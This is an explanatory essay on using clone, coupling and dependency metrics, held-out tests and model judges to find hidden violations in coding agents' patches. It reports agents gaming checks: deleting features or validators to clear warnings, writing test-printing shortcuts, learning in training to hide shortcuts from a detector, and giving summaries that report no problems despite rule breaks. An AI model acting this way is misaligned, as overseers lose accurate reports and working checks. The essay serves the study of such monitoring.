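Clone and conformance metrics could help a reviewer decide which of an agent's changes to examine first. Explicit dependency rules can already do this for the violations they describe. Nobody appears to have tested whether a rise in duplication or coupling also indicates hidden violations, and most such warnings would probably be false alarms.

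The argument for using the metrics has three premises:

1. Some violations that tests miss leave a trace in the structure of the code.
2. Tools can measure that trace cheaply.
3. Changes with an unusual trace are more likely than other changes to contain a violation.

If all three are true, a team that can't review everything should start with the unusual changes. A warning can be useful even if it is often wrong, because it only has to improve the order in which people review changes.

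### Which violations leave a trace

A violation is visible in a program's structure if it repeats code or changes how parts of the program connect. The web shop's tests could miss any of these five violations.

| Violation | Trace in the code |
|---|---|
| **The team asked for a shared discount library, but no program uses it** | Files that nothing imports |
| **A page has its own copy of the tax calculation** | A new clone |
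| **A page reads the database directly** | A new dependency from `ui` to `storage` |
| **The discount calculator is in the right place but uses the wrong formula** | None |
| **A page doesn't check whether the customer may see an order** | None, unless a rule requires such pages to import the check |

Suppose the calculator takes 10% off when the team wanted 15%. The right and wrong versions have the same imports, length and complexity, so only a test or a person who knows the correct discount can find the fault.

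The unused library resembles the faults in *Building to the Test*, where some agents wrote demos that bypassed the library. A search for unused files could find some of those faults, but it would also flag a good new library that no program uses yet.

*SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work on evolving projects, describes patches that passed the tests for a new feature but put logic in the wrong place or suppressed a problem too broadly. These selected examples don't show how common such faults are. One patch also made three existing tests fail, so its fault was not fully hidden.

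An overall quality score is unlikely to replace specific traces. *Benchmarking the Titans* (2026) compared correctness with a combined quality score for 340 C# programs written by four language models and found a correlation of 0.075, which means the score accounts for less than 1% of the variation in correctness. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) found a somewhat closer relation. Programs that passed their tests had fewer maintainability warnings, though they also tended to be larger. Both studies compared passing programs with failing ones, but a reviewer has to find faults among changes that all pass.

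### The closest direct tests

No published study appears to have tested whether clone or coupling measurements can identify changes known to contain hidden violations. The closest is *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026), which tested rule checkers on 30 pull requests in ten open-source projects. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 of the pull requests and left the other five correct. Most of the defects broke a project's own rules, such as a ban on importing a web route into the data layer.

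Nine free analysis tools, run without project rules, together found eight of the 31 defects. Three of the eight were forbidden dependencies between Rust packages that happened to create a cycle, which stopped the program from compiling. CodeAssure, a commercial checker that had each project's rules, detected all 31, seven of them only partially.

This supports the second premise only for teams that have already written down their rules. Most of the expense is in finding and stating the rules, and the check itself is cheap. Giving Claude Sonnet 5.5 CodeAssure's findings raised its average cost per repair from $0.06 to $0.17, including the checker.

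The perfect detection score is less impressive than it looks, because CodeAssure's rules covered the types of defect that were planted. Wynter also works for the company that makes CodeAssure. No tool raised a false alarm on the five correct pull requests, but a tool that wrongly flags 40% of correct changes would still have about an 8% chance of flagging none of the five.

Yu and colleagues' benchmark could supply the missing test, because it labels agents' patches by whether they violate a project's design constraints. Researchers could count the clones and new dependencies in every patch that passed its tests, then compare the patches that violate constraints with those that don't. They should report results for constraints about reuse and boundaries separately from the others, since these counts would not detect a violation of, for example, a constraint about which error to catch.

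### Checking one change

A team could check each pull request in six steps:

1. **Measure before and after.** Run the same tools with the same settings on the repository without the change and with it.
2. **Keep only what the change added.** List new clones and new dependencies, so that old problems don't count against the author.
3. **Discount moved code.** Remove lines that the author only relocated.
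4. **Adjust for size.** Divide the new cloned lines by all new lines, or compare the change with others of similar size.
5. **Compare with the project's history.** Find out how unusual the result is for this project.
6. **Send outliers to a reviewer.** Include the file, the line and the existing code that the new code repeats.

*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) uses a similar before-and-after comparison on patches that passed their tests, subtracting the warnings each patch removed from those it added. This net count works for comparing models, but a reviewer should see the additions separately. Otherwise, a change that removes one forbidden import and adds another would score zero.

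The discount page adds seven non-blank lines of code. Suppose a second pull request adds 400 lines for a newsletter, moving 100 of them from another file and copying 90 from the tax calculation. If the team compared all 400 lines with the old repository, both the moved and the copied lines would match, and 47.5% of the change would look cloned. Excluding the moved lines reduces the share to 90 / 300, or 30%.

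| Measurement | Discount page | Newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| **New lines, without moved code** | 7 | 300 |
| **New lines that repeat existing code** | 0 | 90 |
| **Cloned share** | 0% | 30% |
| **Cloned share that 95% of similar past changes stay below** | 10% | 12% |
| **New dependencies between folders** | `ui` → `storage` | None |
| **Reason for review** | New dependency | Unusual duplication |

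The clone detector misses `show_amount` because the function is too short, so only the dependency check flags the discount page. That check would work even without a written rule if no earlier change had made `ui` depend on `storage`. But if a few old pages already read the database directly, the new page would look normal, and the check would need a written rule to flag it.

Comparing changes with recent history can also hide a slow decline. If every change duplicates slightly more than the one before, no single change stands out, and the threshold rises along with the duplication. The team can avoid this by comparing changes with a fixed earlier period instead of the most recent months.

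New folders need attention too, because existing rules may not cover them. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (Böckeler, 2026) describes building a TypeScript application with agents and adding dependency rules halfway through. The rules worked, but Böckeler had to add another requiring every new file to be inside the planned folder structure.

Raw coupling counts were much less useful in Böckeler's application. Working from those counts, Claude Opus 4.7 criticized a component that Böckeler had deliberately designed to connect the others. It also called a shared data format a "god module", although sharing one is a common design. Böckeler suggests using coupling counts mainly to set review priorities, for instance by paying more attention when an agent changes a file with ten or more callers. Unlike using the counts to detect violations, this doesn't assume that high coupling is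 a fault.

### Why most warnings would be false

Hidden violations may be rare, and then even a fairly good flag produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes contain a violation. A flag catches 60% of them and wrongly marks 10% of the other changes:

true alarms = 0.60 × 20 = 12

false alarms = 0.10 × 980 = 98

Only 12 of the 110 flagged changes, or 11%, contain a violation, and the flag misses eight others. Still, 110 changes chosen at random would contain about two violations, so reviewing the flagged changes finds more than five times as many. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long a review takes. At 15 minutes per review, the team would spend 27.5 hours to find 12 violations, or about 2.3 hours per violation.

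The result depends heavily on how common violations are. Ghimire and Damian confirmed a broken dependency rule in 0.29% of agent-assisted commits. At that rate, the same flag would produce about two true alarms and 100 false ones per 1,000 commits. A checker that has the exact rule raises far fewer false alarms.

Even a tool with very high published precision can have this problem. In *Automated Classification of Overfitting Patches with Statically Extracted Code Features*, Ye, Gu and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to find automatically generated bug fixes that pass the tests but are wrong. The classifier uses 202 features of the code, including whether a patch copies or moves existing code. It had a precision of 94.7% and a recall of 70.0%.

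But 8,299 of the 10,302 patches in the collection were wrong. If the two figures hold for the whole collection, the tool wrongly flagged about 16% of the correct patches. At the same error rates, 1,000 changes with 20 violations would produce 14 true alarms and about 159 false ones, so precision would fall to 8%. The error rates could be even worse in practice, because people wrote the correct patches and repair tools wrote the wrong ones, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell human patches from tool-generated ones.

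A second flag could help if it is independent of the first among violating changes and among non-violating ones. This means that within each group, a change that triggers one flag is no more or less likely to trigger the other. If both flags have the error rates from the first example, the team can review only the changes that trigger both flags, or all changes that trigger at least one.

| Changes sent to review | Violations found, of 20 | False alarms | Precision |
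|---|---|---|---|
| **One flag** | 12 | 98 | 11% |
| **Both independent flags** | 7.2 | 9.8 | 42% |
| **Either independent flag** | 16.8 | 186.2 | 8% |

Clone and coupling flags are unlikely to be independent. A large feature with no violations may trigger both because it adds many functions and imports. A violation may trigger only the clone flag, because an agent that copies a calculation doesn't need to import it. Suppose each flag catches 12 of 20 violations and only four violations trigger both, the fewest possible. Suppose also that half of each flag's false alarms trigger the other flag. Requiring both flags would then catch four violations with 49 false alarms, a precision of 8%, which is worse than using one flag.

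Accepting either flag would work better in that case. It would find all 20 violations but raise 147 false alarms, for a precision of 12%. A team should therefore measure how its flags overlap before deciding how to combine them. Adjusting for size should also reduce the false alarms the flags share.

If an agent handles the review, false alarms can lead it to change correct code. Wynter asked agents to review the five correct pull requests and fix any problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 64% of its runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 edited the code in 80% of its runs and removed the new feature in the rest. The agents left the code alone when the checker reported nothing to fix, but their instructions also differed in those runs.

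### Held-out tests and language-model judges

Held-out tests check behavior directly, so they can find the wrong discount formula, which structural metrics can't detect. They would not find the second price formatter, because both formatters currently print the same result. Someone also has to write the tests and keep them hidden from the agent.

Failing a held-out test doesn't show that an agent took a shortcut. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems with visible tests they could edit. On the 145 problems with clear requirements, nine solutions by Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Human reviewers judged four of these to be honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. In three other cases, Claude Code passed all the held-out tests with a method that didn't solve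 the problem in general. The gap that Zhao and colleagues measured between visible and held-out scores also combines shortcuts with lack of skill.

Gabor and colleagues also had language models judge the solutions from Codex and Claude Code. On the clear problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest solution and missed no known case, and GPT-4.1 made no known errors. However, the whole sample had only 12 confirmed cases, and people did not check every solution that the automated methods passed. Gabor and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble with large codebases.

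Later results fit that expectation. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six language models detect reward hacking in writing and programming, using 5,021 cases from six datasets. The best model's AUC was 0.962, meaning it gave a randomly chosen hack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean case about 96% of the time. But the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets where agents used tools over many turns. Those datasets also differed from the others in their tasks and kinds of hacking, so transcript length may not be the cause.

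False-alarm rates in *RH-Detect* ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. At 2.2%, a judge would wrongly flag about 22 of the 980 sound changes in the base-rate example, compared with 98 for the invented flag. If it also caught 12 violations, its precision would be 36%. This estimate is rough because ordinary pull requests differ from the benchmark's clean cases.

Fixed rules can still do better than a judge on a known kind of violation. In *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026), an agent matched fictional orders with delivery records and could improperly raise its visible score by removing unfinished orders from the list or marking them complete. Kezendirane tested whether monitors could distinguish these acts from honest failures.

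| Monitor | Improper attempts caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| **Two fixed rules** | 14 | 1 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 9 | 1 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, told which two acts count** | 13 | 20 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, told to judge the effect on the score** | 4 | 0 |

The rules were almost certain to do well because they use the same definitions as the correct answers, but they can't detect violations outside those definitions. Kezendirane tried a third trick, in which the agent added irrelevant orders and completed them to raise the percentage. The rules did not cover this trick, and Gemini flagged none of the 30 cases, although it usually described the agent's actions correctly. A judge may therefore describe new behavior correctly without recognizing it as a violation.

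Judges have a clearer advantage in assessing whether a design makes sense. Böckeler also had a model read the application's code with detailed instructions about modularity. It found three nearly identical files for handling web requests and a page that reimplemented the way other pages called the server. Giving the model the coupling counts led to no further findings, and a second run found an issue that the first had missed. This was one developer's experience with one application, without a count of false reports.

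The evidence on how well model judges assess code quality is mixed. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a study in which models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. Su and colleagues found that models struggled with design decisions involving several modules, where a dependency graph may be most useful. A team could therefore use rules to check known boundaries, held-out tests to check behavior, and a judge for changes that neither can assess.

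### When the metric becomes a target

A metric becomes less useful as a warning when an agent works to improve it. The agent can edit a copied block until the detector no longer matches it, or replace a forbidden import with a copy of the imported code. In Chapados and colleagues' study, agents that received complexity reports nearly eliminated structural erosion, mostly by splitting functions.

Some of these changes are improvements, and others move the problem elsewhere. Böckeler's limits on file and function length led to useful refactoring, but they also produced long chains of small components that passed many values to one another. Böckeler let the agent raise the complexity limit slightly, and it often did so instead of simplifying the code, though it suggested good refactorings when pressed. Prompts for tidier code can also reduce correctness, which fell by an average of 2.3 percentage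 points with the two prompts Orlanski and colleagues used.

Deleting the new code is the simplest way to clear a warning. Wynter counted how often agents removed a feature the pull request had added, in 125 runs per model and condition. In the third condition, the checker also reported deleted files.

| Model | Reviewing alone | With findings | With findings and a deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|
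| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5.5** | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1** | 44 | 17 | 0 |

A tool that checked only whether the violation was gone would have counted these deletions as successes. The deletion check prevented most of them but did not cover deletions within a file that the agent kept. In 21 Python repairs across the study, the agent kept the file but deleted a validator (code that checks data) because it depended on a forbidden layer. This satisfied the import rule, but the program no longer checked the data.

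Training an agent against a detector creates stronger pressure to evade it. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on programming problems with prompts that permitted shortcuts. Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of its passing solutions were shortcuts, such as printing the expected answers to the visible tests.

One penalty came from a detector based on the words in the code. After 240 training steps, the detector's AUC had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, so it usually rated shortcuts as less suspicious than honest solutions. In effect, the penalty had taught the model to hide its shortcuts. The model had largely stopped writing comments in them, and 46% of its passing solutions in training were shortcuts again.

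A penalty based on 22 fixed features worked better. These features recorded edits to the tests and matches between values in the code and the visible test cases. After the same number of steps, only 1.2% of passing solutions were shortcuts. With just the seven features about matching values, the share was already 10.5% after 120 steps. That difference is hard to explain, because in this experiment the model couldn't edit the tests and the features about test edits did no better than chance. The result is therefore weak evidence that fixed features resist evasion in general.

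Neither detector measured clones or dependencies, and nobody appears to have trained an agent against those metrics. A clone detector that matches text might fail much as the word-based detector did, since an agent can reword code and keep its logic. To evade an import rule, an agent has to change how parts of the program connect, but it can do that with re-exported names or dynamic loading.

Teams can reduce an agent's incentive to game metrics by using some of them only for review, without showing them to the agent or rewarding it for a good score. Dependency rules are safer to use as feedback, because removing the forbidden import is usually what the team wants. The team still has to check that the feature works and that the agent hasn't copied the code it was no longer allowed to import.

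### Fixed rules still stop ordinary errors

Fixed rules are still useful even if agents can evade them, because many violations are probably mistakes that the agent can correct once someone points them out. When agents received the checker's findings, the share of Wynter's runs that fixed every planted defect, compiled and kept the feature rose from 26% to 69% for Haiku and roughly doubled for the other two models, reaching 90% for Sonnet and 93% for Fable. These agents also got a second attempt if problems remained, so the findings may not account for the whole improvement.

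A checker's findings can also lead an agent to overlook problems the checker missed. In one pull request, four function calls needed the same correction, but the checker reported only one. Haiku corrected only that call in four of five runs, although it corrected all four in every run without the checker.

In *From prompt rules to failing tests*, developer Glenn Gillen reports testing written instructions and automatic checks in a few hundred agent sessions with five models from two companies. Gillen set out to show that instructions fail under pressure, but current models followed stated rules surprisingly well. The same instruction file failed almost every time with a model from the previous generation.

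One rule in Gillen's small Python service is almost the same as the web shop's. Code that handles web requests must not access stored data directly, and import-linter reports an error if it does. Gillen ran the check at three points: when the agent tried to finish, before a commit, and on the server before a merge. The error message could go back to the agent, which then got another chance to correct the code.

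Sessions that broke rules still passed every functional test, and the agent's summaries reported no problems. The import check could detect these violations whichever model had written the code. Gillen also warns that an agent with command-line access could delete the configuration file. Wynter made the rule files read-only for the agent, and a team can get the same protection by running the final check on a server whose configuration only people can change.
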